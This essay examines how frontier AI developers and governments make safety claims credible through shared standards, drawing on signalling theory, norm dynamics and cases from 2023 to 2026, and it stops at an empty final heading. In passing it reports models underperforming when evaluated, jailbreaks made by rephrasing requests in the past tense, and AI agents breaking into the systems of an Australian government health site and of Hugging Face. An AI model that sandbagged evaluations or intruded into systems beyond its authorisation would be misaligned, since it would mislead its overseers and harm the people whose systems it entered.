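# How AI developers and governments gain credibility through shared safety standards

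## What is a shared safety standard, and what does it mean for an AI developer to be credible?

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement for how companies test, secure, release or report on their systems, precise enough that someone can judge whether a company meets it. It becomes a shared standard once several independent actors adopt it, whether or not it is law. Most of the discussion concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the most capable level of the time. These companies have written their own safety policies, and governments have begun to turn parts of those policies into guidance and legislation. The motives of both include safety and the wish to be believed when they say they take the dangers of AI seriously. Keeping a standard that others also keep is one way to persuade people who cannot see their internal work.

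Credibility is the degree to which an audience has good reason to believe what an actor says about its intentions, competence or conduct. A company can have an excellent reputation without being credible if nobody could have found out that the reputation was false.

### What outsiders cannot see

A developer knows what data it trained its model on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests. Much of this stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than their public ones, so an outsider who tests the public product may not be testing the most important system. Few outsiders can repeat the work, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also depend largely on what the company chooses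 to tell them about how much money and computing power it devotes to safety and what it plans to build next.

Companies do not seem to be growing more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly scoring of developers' openness, put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But adding companies cannot explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, as reported in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

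Some of the secrecy is justified. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers already withhold details of how an attacker might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could help the attacker. But secrecy can also make a careless developer look much like a careful one from outside, and the careless one can make similar claims while spending less.

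### Three doubts and many audiences

Suppose a company announces that it tests every model for biological-weapons risk before release. A listener may doubt the company's intention, because it might not hold back a model that did badly if a rival were about to launch. They may doubt its competence, because the test might miss a real danger. They may also doubt its compliance, because the company might not have run the test on this particular model or acted on the result.

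Evidence that settles one of these doubts may not settle the others. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) draw on research that distinguishes trust in artefacts, which rests mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people and institutions, which also depends on motives and integrity. They acknowledge that the mechanisms they propose, including outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws and the sharing of incidents, mostly do not address motives. Safety standards have a similar limit. Outsiders can use them to judge a company's conduct, but that conduct is only indirect evidence of what the company will do when keeping its word is against its interests.

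Competence is also harder than it sounds, because a sincere developer that ran every test it promised may still be wrong about its model. Experimenters have observed models that do worse under evaluation than in other settings, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes researchers who got past safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

Who is listening matters as well:

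- **Regulators** need to know whether a company did what the rules or its own policy required.
- **Customers** who build products on a model must answer for those products. A safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use, would help them, but frontier developers do not currently make such cases available, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found.
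- **Investors** have to price the danger. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026 acknowledged risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons to systems escaping human control, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026).
- **Staff** see more than anyone outside, and they can resign or report what they see.
- **Rival developers** want to know whether restraint on their part will meet with restraint. Avin and colleagues give the case of incident reports: a company has little reason to disclose its own failures if it cannot trust competitors to disclose theirs.
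- **Other governments** may carry the consequences of a model that a company trained abroad. After an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website, the government in Canberra called the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing.
- **The public** bears many of the risks and has the least means of checking.

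A confidential report to a government laboratory may reassure the regulator but not the customer. So calling a developer credible makes little sense without saying to whom and about what.

### Norms, standards and commitments

People often use "norm," "standard" and "commitment" interchangeably, but the differences matter. A norm is a shared expectation, not necessarily written down, about how a certain kind of actor should behave, such as the expectation that developers test dangerous models before release. A document that specifies which tests to run, at what stage, and which results block a release is a standard. A commitment is a named actor's promise about its own future conduct, such as a company's signed statement that it will follow that document.

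Developers can make safety commitments without having a usable shared standard. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Whether these commitments amount to a usable standard depends on how precisely someone specifies what auditors should check.

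### The forms a standard can take

The loosest form is a policy that one company writes for itself and can rewrite at will, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities.

Common practice is what most developers do without a joint rulebook. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, receives them before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The arrangement is fragile. In September 2026, the institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The following month, a minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

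An industry group can write down practices as guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, did this in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

Dedicated organisations write formal standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do so worldwide, CEN and CENELEC in Europe, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. NIST also issues guidance. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies released ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, as ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

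Law is the most binding form. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for the reporting of incidents.

The last two forms are not fully separate, because legislators often borrow from standards. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point to European product safety law, which since the 1980s has relied on standards bodies for technical detail, such as what "sufficiently robust" means for a given product. They propose a similar route for AI. Developers would pilot safety practices with academics and civil society, and these practices would become national and international standards, which legislators could eventually make compulsory.

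### One requirement, followed through every form

The biological-weapons test is partway through this process and appears in company policy in some detail. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" biological or chemical capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm, and the company must apply security controls and safeguards. A "Critical" model could open new paths, and OpenAI must then halt further development until its safeguards meet a specified standard. OpenAI has also committed to publishing the scope of its testing and its reasons for deploying a model, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

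The test is also common practice, at least on paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates the frameworks of twelve companies, and eleven of the entries name biological weapons or the broader category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The exception is Cohere's, which gives malware and child sexual exploitation as its examples of malicious use. But the companies differ considerably on what counts as passing. xAI and Magic set their thresholds by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, while OpenAI's levels describe the kind of harm a model could make possible. Two companies could therefore follow their own policies and reach different verdicts on the same model.

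Industry guidance has only partly narrowed the gap. The Frontier Model Forum brief covers safety evaluations in general, addressing what to evaluate, how to do it, and how to interpret the results. According to the brief, researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. Anthropic has also promised in its policy to share worrying findings about such weapons with the Forum and with government institutes.

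Formal standards lag further behind. The British institute has tested models on biological research tasks, but safety institutes in different countries use different assessments, and OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the mismatch between British and American ones, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. In October 2026 the institute set out plans to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and added that it does not seek to mandate requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

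Legislation addresses the test only indirectly. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a Code of Practice published the next year gives developers of the most advanced models guidance on evaluating them and on assessing and reducing risk. SB 53 concerns the framework in which a developer describes its tests. Neither law requires every company to run the same biological test. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would go further and make companies allow independent evaluation, with "significant penalties" for breaches, but it has not yet published a draft bill. The legal requirements are therefore more enforceable than company policies but less detailed. A court can punish a developer for ignoring the law, but the company's own document is still where readers can learn what it tested for.

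### Producing, adopting and complying

A developer can help write a standard, declare that the standard applies to it, and behave as the standard requires. It can do any one of these without the others.

In June 2026, OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, its proposal for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the proposal as asking Congress to write existing and pending state laws, including SB 53, into federal law and then override the states. Anthropic and Google have also published blueprints, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Writing a proposal may show that a company has thought about the problem, but it is not evidence that the company meets the requirements it recommends to others.

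Developers and governments can even commit to standards before they have finished writing them. In November 2026, ten AI companies and several governments backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", whose signatories agreed to develop common technical standards and adhere to them. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

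His objection concerns compliance. Anderljung and colleagues write that a standard addresses a danger only to the extent that companies comply with it. Outsiders have so far had little chance to find out whether companies do, because most company frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which experts lack scientific or technical consensus from those where consensus exists but implementation fails. It also covers a third class, conflicts with established methods of risk management. The distinction between the first two matters when judging a developer that falls short. If a company tests badly because nobody yet knows how to test well, its rivals share the problem. But a company that skips a test everybody agrees on is failing to comply, and it deserves less trust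 for that reason.

### Standards, incentives and evidence

In the June 2025 essay *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, argues that governing frontier AI requires not only standards for safety and security but also incentives for the leading developers to follow them and evidence that they do.

Brundage uses "standards" to mean a detailed and mutually agreed account of what counts as safe and secure enough. The everyday sense includes a policy that one company wrote for itself, but his does not, because nobody else has agreed to it. He also does not require a standards organisation to codify the text, and he remarks that technical standards often sit behind paywalls where few people read them.

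Incentives are whatever makes it worthwhile for a company to comply. Brundage would like a federal law that fines violators, but he also lists other sources of pressure: government and corporate purchasing rules, investors' checks before a large loan, insurers' criteria, and consumer scorecards. He prefers to have several at once, partly because a company unconcerned about its insurance premium may still fear a lawsuit, and partly because a single source of pressure is easier to capture.

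In his account, evidence comes from openness, outside assessment (up to full audits, in which an independent party examines non-public material) and protection for whistleblowers. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the silence of employees who fear for their jobs, but if employees can report violations safely, their silence counts in the company's favour.

The same division applies to the biological-weapons test. The written requirement specifies what the developer must do and gives everyone else something to check against. By itself, though, it gives the developer no reason to run the test in a week when a competitor is about to launch, and it gives a customer in another country no way to learn whether the company ran it. Brundage's own example is the EU, where the AI Act provides the fines and the Code of Practice provides the standards, but the role of outside assessment was still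 in dispute when he wrote.

Incentives can also ease doubt about a company's intentions, which standards and evidence of past conduct address only indirectly. An outsider has less need to judge a company's motives if skipping the test would cost the company more than running it. But even a heavy fine has that effect only if someone is likely to see evidence that the test was skipped.

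## Why would adopting a standard make anyone believe a developer?

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's motives, but they can look at what it gives up and ask whether a company with worse motives would have given up as much. If it would not have, economists call the action a costly signal. Their theory of these signals began with a problem about hiring.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described employers who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. Every applicant claims to be productive, so employers learn nothing from the claim. They can learn something from a degree, as long as studying is harder for unproductive applicants. This is true even in Spence's model, where studying does not make anyone a better worker. If the extra pay for graduates makes up for the effort of a productive student but not for that of an unproductive one, only productive people will get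 degrees, and graduates will be worth the higher pay to employers.

A safety standard can sort developers in the same way. A company that already tests its models thoroughly has little left to do when it adopts a standard on testing. One that has neglected testing must hire people, build the tests and perhaps hold back a model it was about to sell.

### A worked example

Suppose credibility is worth 4 to any developer, counting the customers it wins and the inspections it avoids. Meeting the standard costs a careful developer 2 and a careless one 6. The careful developer gains 2 by joining (4 − 2), while the careless one would lose 2 (4 − 6), so only the careful one joins. In this separating outcome, an observer who initially gave each developer a 50% chance of being careful can tell them apart by whether they joined.

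If the standard is instead easy to meet, with a burden of 0.5 for the careful developer and 1 for the careless one, both join. The observer cannot tell them apart and still gives each a 50% chance of being careful. In this pooling outcome, the observer may reward adoption with less than the full 4, but both developers would still benefit from joining if the reward were only 2. Neither can comfortably stay out, because people would suspect a developer that refused such an easy standard.

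A very demanding standard fails too. If adopting it costs the careful developer 5 and the other developer 9, neither adopts it, because even the careful developer would spend more than it gets back. The observer's estimate again stays at 50%. Adoption separates the two companies only when the value of credibility lies between their costs, so a stricter standard is not always more informative. Costs can also change. If a rival is about to launch and the careful developer's cost rises from 2 to 5, the careful developer will drop the standard even though it cares about safety as much as before.

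The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock writes in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) that developers can send easy signals without changing their behaviour much, but more demanding signals may be incompatible with competitive success.

### Pretending to comply

So far the careless developer has had to meet the standard or stay out. It usually has a third option, which is to sign up, publish a policy and skip the work. Suppose that pretending costs it 1, and that an auditor, a journalist or an employee exposes it with probability *p*. On exposure it loses the 4 and pays 10 more in fines, lawsuits and lost business. On average, pretending brings it

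(1 − *p*) × 4 − 1 − 10*p* = 3 − 14*p*.

A careless developer gains on average by pretending to be careful until *p*, the chance of exposure, reaches 3/14, or about 21%. Above that, it does better to stay out. At a 10% chance of exposure, pretending still earns 1.6 on average, so careless developers adopt too. An observer who sees an adopter that nobody has exposed can then raise the estimated probability that it is careful only from 50% to about 53%.

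Whether pretending is profitable depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If a pretender who is exposed loses only the 4, the average gain becomes 3 − 4*p*, and pretending is profitable until the chance of exposure reaches 75%. A voluntary commitment with no fine for breaking it is close to this case.

Heavy penalties can also deter the careful developer, because inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse it with probability *q*, and it suffers the same losses, its average gain from honest compliance falls from 2 to 2 − 14*q*. If *q* is above about 14%, it will stay out as well. Wrongful accusations are a real worry because experts have not settled how to run many of the tests.

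Nobody has measured these quantities for an actual AI standard, so 21% is not an estimate of how much auditing the industry needs. The example does show that how much an observer can learn from adoption depends on how much adopting the standard would cost an insincere company and how likely someone would be to notice that it was pretending. A sincere company may spend heavily on compliance and still prove little if a careless one could produce the same paperwork for almost nothing.

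Enforcement can even make compliance less revealing. If inspectors are certain to catch pretenders and a new law imposes a fine of 3 on any developer that stays outside the standard, a careless developer will comply and lose 2 rather than pay the fine. The public gets the tests it wanted, which may be all a regulator cares about. But a rival or foreign government that wants to know how the company would behave without the law can no longer learn this from its compliance, and must again put the chance that the company is careful at 50%.

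### Four ways to pay

Political scientists used Spence's idea to explain how governments make threats believable. In 1997, James Fearon distinguished sinking costs, where a government spends money it cannot recover, from tying hands, where it arranges to suffer later if it backs down. Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, noticed that these differ in two ways: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds the two missing combinations, installment costs and reducible costs.

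He then tested all four on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
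|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | None | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now | Recovers some or all of the cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids the cost | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

In three of the four experiments, a signal with a small cost was no more credible than one with no cost. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. In the experiment on reducible costs, credibility rose with each increase in cost.

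That exception needs some caution because the wording alone seems to have moved people by more than a point. When the cost is zero, the four threats are the same in substance, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Reducible costs started with the lowest score and ended almost level with tying hands. The participants were also judging threats of war between imaginary countries, whereas a safety standard involves a promise of restraint from a company that people may already distrust. It seems safer to conclude from the study that token costs rarely persuade than that one mechanism works best.

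*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applied the four mechanisms to AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that leads to a political, reputational or monetary loss for the sender if they fail to follow through.

Their examples of tying hands include public commitments to test and evaluate models. A company that makes such a commitment suffers if people catch it breaking its word, but it can often rewrite the promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a third-level model without the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised for the fourth. Anthropic answered that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version defined capability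 thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic has since dropped a more important pledge, to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate.

A developer sinks costs when it builds a testing facility, because it can't recover the money whatever it does next. It takes on installment costs when it commits to monitoring incidents in real time, which it must pay for every year, so observers have to guess whether it will keep paying. Quek points out that a sender that could stop paying its installments may also need to tie its hands, so that stopping would bring a penalty. He adds that one action can involve several kinds of cost, as with an American nuclear base abroad, which is expensive to build and then to maintain.

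With reducible costs, the least intuitive kind, the developer pays at the start and gets some of the money back if it does what it promised. One example in the executive summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the report, is investment in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. A company will find this work useful later if it means to look for dangerous behaviour in its models, and will otherwise have wasted much of it.

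### Why taking part in standards development counts as a reducible cost

The same summary lists a commitment to help develop standards for AI investment as an example of reducible costs. This example is narrower than safety standards, but the same reasoning applies to them. Quek's account of how senders recover their costs helps explain that reasoning.

Quek describes three routes. First, a government that buys weapons early has already paid part of the cost of a war. Similarly, a developer whose engineers help write a testing procedure has already done some of the work of meeting it. Second, bomb shelters reduce the damage a war would do, and a developer that knows early what a standard will require can build its systems to suit, which is cheaper than altering them later. The third route is political. Leaders who raised taxes for defence look far-sighted if war comes, and a company that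 spent money on a standard before anyone required it may look far-sighted when regulators adopt it.

In each case, the developer recovers the cost of helping to write the standard only by meeting it. A developer that plans to ignore the finished standard would be paying staff to attend meetings and getting nothing back, so participation can be evidence that a developer intends to comply.

But an insincere developer can benefit from a seat on the committee in other ways. It can argue for weaker requirements, slow the work down or learn what its rivals are planning. It can do all of this without keeping any promise, so these benefits don't add to its credibility. An observer therefore learns little from the fact that a company took part, and would learn more from which requirements it supported and whether it could already meet them.

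Some standards work falls under a different heading. Imbrie and colleagues classify common standards for collecting incident data and common certification for AI auditors as installment costs, presumably because complying with them brings expenses year after year.

### Two signals from 2023

*Decoding Intentions* examines two companies that did more than make public statements. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document describing the model's dangers and the company's precautions. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude.

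OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes problems such as convincing but subtly false text, and the steps the company took before release. Imbrie and colleagues found that researchers had received it well but that it seemed to have done less to show a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. They blame the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as an inconspicuous research preview of an older model, but it started a rush among competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. This agrees with Rosenstock's point that companies cannot choose which of their actions others treat as signals.

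The explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that publishing the card required little sacrifice. OpenAI described the dangers and launched the model anyway, and a less careful company could have published something similar. OpenAI also chose what to leave out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, which scores the company's openness about GPT-4, gives it a point for describing how it curated its training data but none for data augmentation, which it did not disclose.

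OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-4 may have been better evidence than the system card it published. According to the card, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so it spent about seven months testing and adjusting a model it could have sold sooner. If a delay counts in Anthropic's favour, OpenAI's should also count for something.

Anthropic delayed releasing its product until another company had released a similarly capable one. Imbrie and colleagues classify the revenue it may have lost as an installment cost that it could not recover. They argue that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, and that the company aimed to promote norms of responsible release, not to win market share later.

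This reading has several problems. Before ChatGPT, few people knew how much money a chatbot could make, so Anthropic may not have thought it was giving up much. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company held back a model for safety or because it was unfinished or too expensive to run. Finally, in Spence's model, the signal must cost a careless company more than a careful one. That is not obvious here, since a careless company with a weak product would also have lost little by waiting.

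Some observers read more into the delay than one decision could support. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance the most capable systems with the company's later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it advertised as raising the industry's bar for intelligence. The company may have been insincere at the start, or it may have changed.

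*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries, calls the second possibility "type shift". In standard signalling models, a sender's character is fixed, but in practice staff leave and leaders change their minds. The paper also describes a "power shift", in which a sender that kept its promises while weak becomes so powerful that the old penalties no longer matter to it. Both problems apply to a small laboratory that becomes one of the world's most valuable companies.

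Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board when it came out in October 2023. Axios (2023) noted media reports that it was one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board removed Altman that November, but he soon returned. The report's comparison favored a competitor of OpenAI, so commercial self-interest does not explain it well.

### Withheld and delayed models in 2026

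Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued in June that AI companies make their money on a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink, and that every week of delay shortens this period. If he is right, delaying a release in 2026 was a much more expensive signal than it was when Anthropic held back the first Claude.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged a broad release irresponsible because the model was so capable at cyberattacks. It gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less responsible actors had similar models.

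In Quek's terms, Anthropic was paying in installments, since it gave up general sales for as long as the restriction lasted. Partners with access could also check, to some extent, whether the model was as dangerous as the company said. That helps with doubts about competence but much less with doubts about motive, because refusing to sell a model for being too powerful is good publicity for a company that wants to impress investors. The restriction also spared Anthropic the legal risk of a customer using the model in an attack.

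OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra under more pressure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In July it had admitted that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google had since disclosed break-ins of their own.

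By then almost any developer would have hesitated to release a model that its own staff did not trust. A second attack could have brought lawsuits and new legislation, so even a careless company had reason to be cautious. The decision is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's intentions. It is somewhat better evidence that the company's internal warnings work, because managers acted on objections the researchers raised before the release.

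On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with safety progress by January. He called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

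The announcement involves several kinds of cost. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had set up highly restricted computing clusters and had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. The lost weeks and the reassigned staff are installment costs. The clusters are closer to a reducible cost, since Anthropic recovers part of the expense if it goes on to train its models securely, as it says it will. It would also want to protect its technology from thieves even if it cared nothing for public safety. The promise to extend the delay ties Anthropic's hands only loosely, because the company decides what counts as enough progress.

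The company's shares, which had begun trading only on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. If the delay caused the rise, it hardly cost the company anything, and careless developers would have good reason to copy it. But the share price is poor evidence either way. The stock joined a group of global share indices the same day, which forces some funds to buy it, and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), from a German investor site, also mentions speculation about strong November revenue. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), from the same site, suggests that investors may expect a safety-first company to fare better with regulators, but concedes that nobody outside can tell what caused the rise.

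Sceptics have other explanations for the delay. Anthropic may have needed those weeks anyway to reorganise its computing, or the delay may help its lobbying. Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both cited their companies' recent pauses that day when they called for tighter rules on advanced AI. Commentators had already argued over Amodei's motives in January, when he published an essay on the dangers of AI. Quartz said it read partly as a positioning statement, while Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the charge that Amodei was protecting his market position and saw a genuine sense of obligation. Neither had much evidence beyond the essay itself, which a developer could easily have published without meaning it.

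The rival explanations fit some of the three decisions better than others. Fear of liability could explain why both companies kept a finished model from customers, but it fits the pretraining delay less well, because a model that does not yet exist cannot harm anyone. Publicity fits the Mythos Preview restriction best. Commercial timing would be a better explanation of the Anthropic delay if training began in January before the safety work had produced any results, and a worse one if the company waited longer while a rival moved ahead. An outside evaluator could help settle this. Weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff about the pace of the company's research. With similar access, someone other than Amodei could confirm when training started and what had changed by then.

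### What a shared standard adds

A company that acts alone chooses what to give up, when to announce it and how to judge the result. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether six weeks is a long delay, or whether Anthropic was more careful than a competitor that announced nothing. When several companies follow the same standard, an observer can compare them. Comparing companies requires measuring them in the same way, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) quotes a description of standards as a way of "establishing consistent measurement".

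OpenAI and Anthropic tried a small version in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was often comparable to or better than Anthropic's own best public models on most of its tests, though o3 refused requests somewhat more often. A company gains little by publishing a result like that, so readers have more reason to believe it than if Claude had done best on every test. OpenAI published its results for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 beside those for its own models. However, each company still designed its own tests, and neither had to repeat the exercise.

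A shared standard also helps people notice when something is missing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a "frontier" model. Critics objected because developers had been publishing such cards for two years and people had come to expect them. Before 2023, people would have concluded nothing from a missing card. But the expectation did not settle the argument, because OpenAI both defined "frontier" and decided that GPT-4.1 was exempt. If other parties had agreed on the definition beforehand, anyone could have checked whether the model met it.

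Who writes the standard matters because a developer can set its own test at a level it already passes. Passing then takes no extra effort and gives outsiders no new reason to believe the developer. A developer has less control over a standard that competitors, customers and independent experts also have to accept. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) favours voluntary standards that come out of open processes of this kind, but presents them as a second-best option when ideal governance is out of reach. Government testing gives the developer even less control over how it is judged. According to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026), in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

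The more companies that have to agree on a standard, the stronger the pressure to make it easy for all of them to meet. If every developer can easily meet a standard, adopting it doesn't help observers tell which developers to believe.

A shared standard can also make it easier for a developer to be cautious. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before it uses newly trained models to help build their successors, but Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. This is defensible, even if a cynic could see a double standard, because a developer that waits alone loses ground to every rival that does not, and it loses much less if they all have to wait. In the worked example, a common rule could reduce the careful developer's loss from 5 to 2, at which point it would join.

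## How does one actor's practice become a norm for everyone?

A developer cannot order its rivals to be as careful as it is. In *Social Norms and Social Roles*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996) called people who try to change what others regard as normal "norm entrepreneurs". He was writing about littering, smoking and recycling. An individual smoker cannot decide whether smoking looks daring or pitiful, but how it looks affects how many people smoke.

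An example can change behaviour without any argument. Sunstein describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. More than a third of the drivers threw the flyer on the street, but almost none did if they had just watched a stranger pick up a discarded fast-food bag and put it in a bin.

Norms can also change quickly, because many people who follow a norm do not much like it. They keep quiet while dissent is hard, but once a few people break with the norm, dissent becomes easier for the next person, and then the next. Sunstein calls this a norm bandwagon. At its tipping point, people begin to disapprove of those who still follow the old norm. He calls a society's rapid shift to new norms a norm cascade.

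Longer testing could become a norm among AI companies after only a few adopt it. Suppose managers at five companies would all like to test models for longer, but each is afraid of looking slow. If two announce longer testing and lose no customers, the other three have less to fear. Eventually, a company that still tests for only a week has to explain why.

### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

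The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink applied these ideas to governments in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), which divides the life of a norm into three stages.

| Stage | Who promotes the norm | Why they promote or adopt it | How it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and the organisations they work through | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
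| Cascade | Governments that have already adopted it, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, the wish to belong, esteem | Praise, censure and material pressure |
| Internalisation | Professions and officials | They take the norm for granted | Training and habit |

Finnemore and Sikkink's example of a norm entrepreneur is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who experienced the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain such people without appealing to altruism or conviction. But they add that many entrepreneurs come to understand their interests differently rather than act against them.

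Women's suffrage shows how the pace changes between the first two stages. After the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, and none did so without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations. About 48 more states followed in the next twenty years, and governments adopted the norm even without domestic pressure. By the third stage the debate is over, and few people today discuss whether women should vote.

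The twenty states of 1930 were about a third of all states at the time. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of states have adopted it. The campaign against landmines fits this pattern, since about 60 states supported a ban by May 1997 and, by the paper's count, 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year. Finnemore and Sikkink call the hypothesis tentative and say that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will.

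Which states adopt the norm also matters. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A ban on landmines needed some of the countries that made them, such as France and Britain, but not all of them. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

With exceptions such as suffrage, a norm usually has to be written into specific rules or adopted by specific organisations before it can spread rapidly, because governments then know what counts as a violation and can coordinate their response.

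A norm can exist even while some actors break it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in how actors justify what they do. The United States explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do if it had not recognised a norm against them. By the same test, publishing a system card was already a norm among AI developers in April 2025, when OpenAI gave a reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without one.

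### Microsoft's campaign for rules in cyberspace

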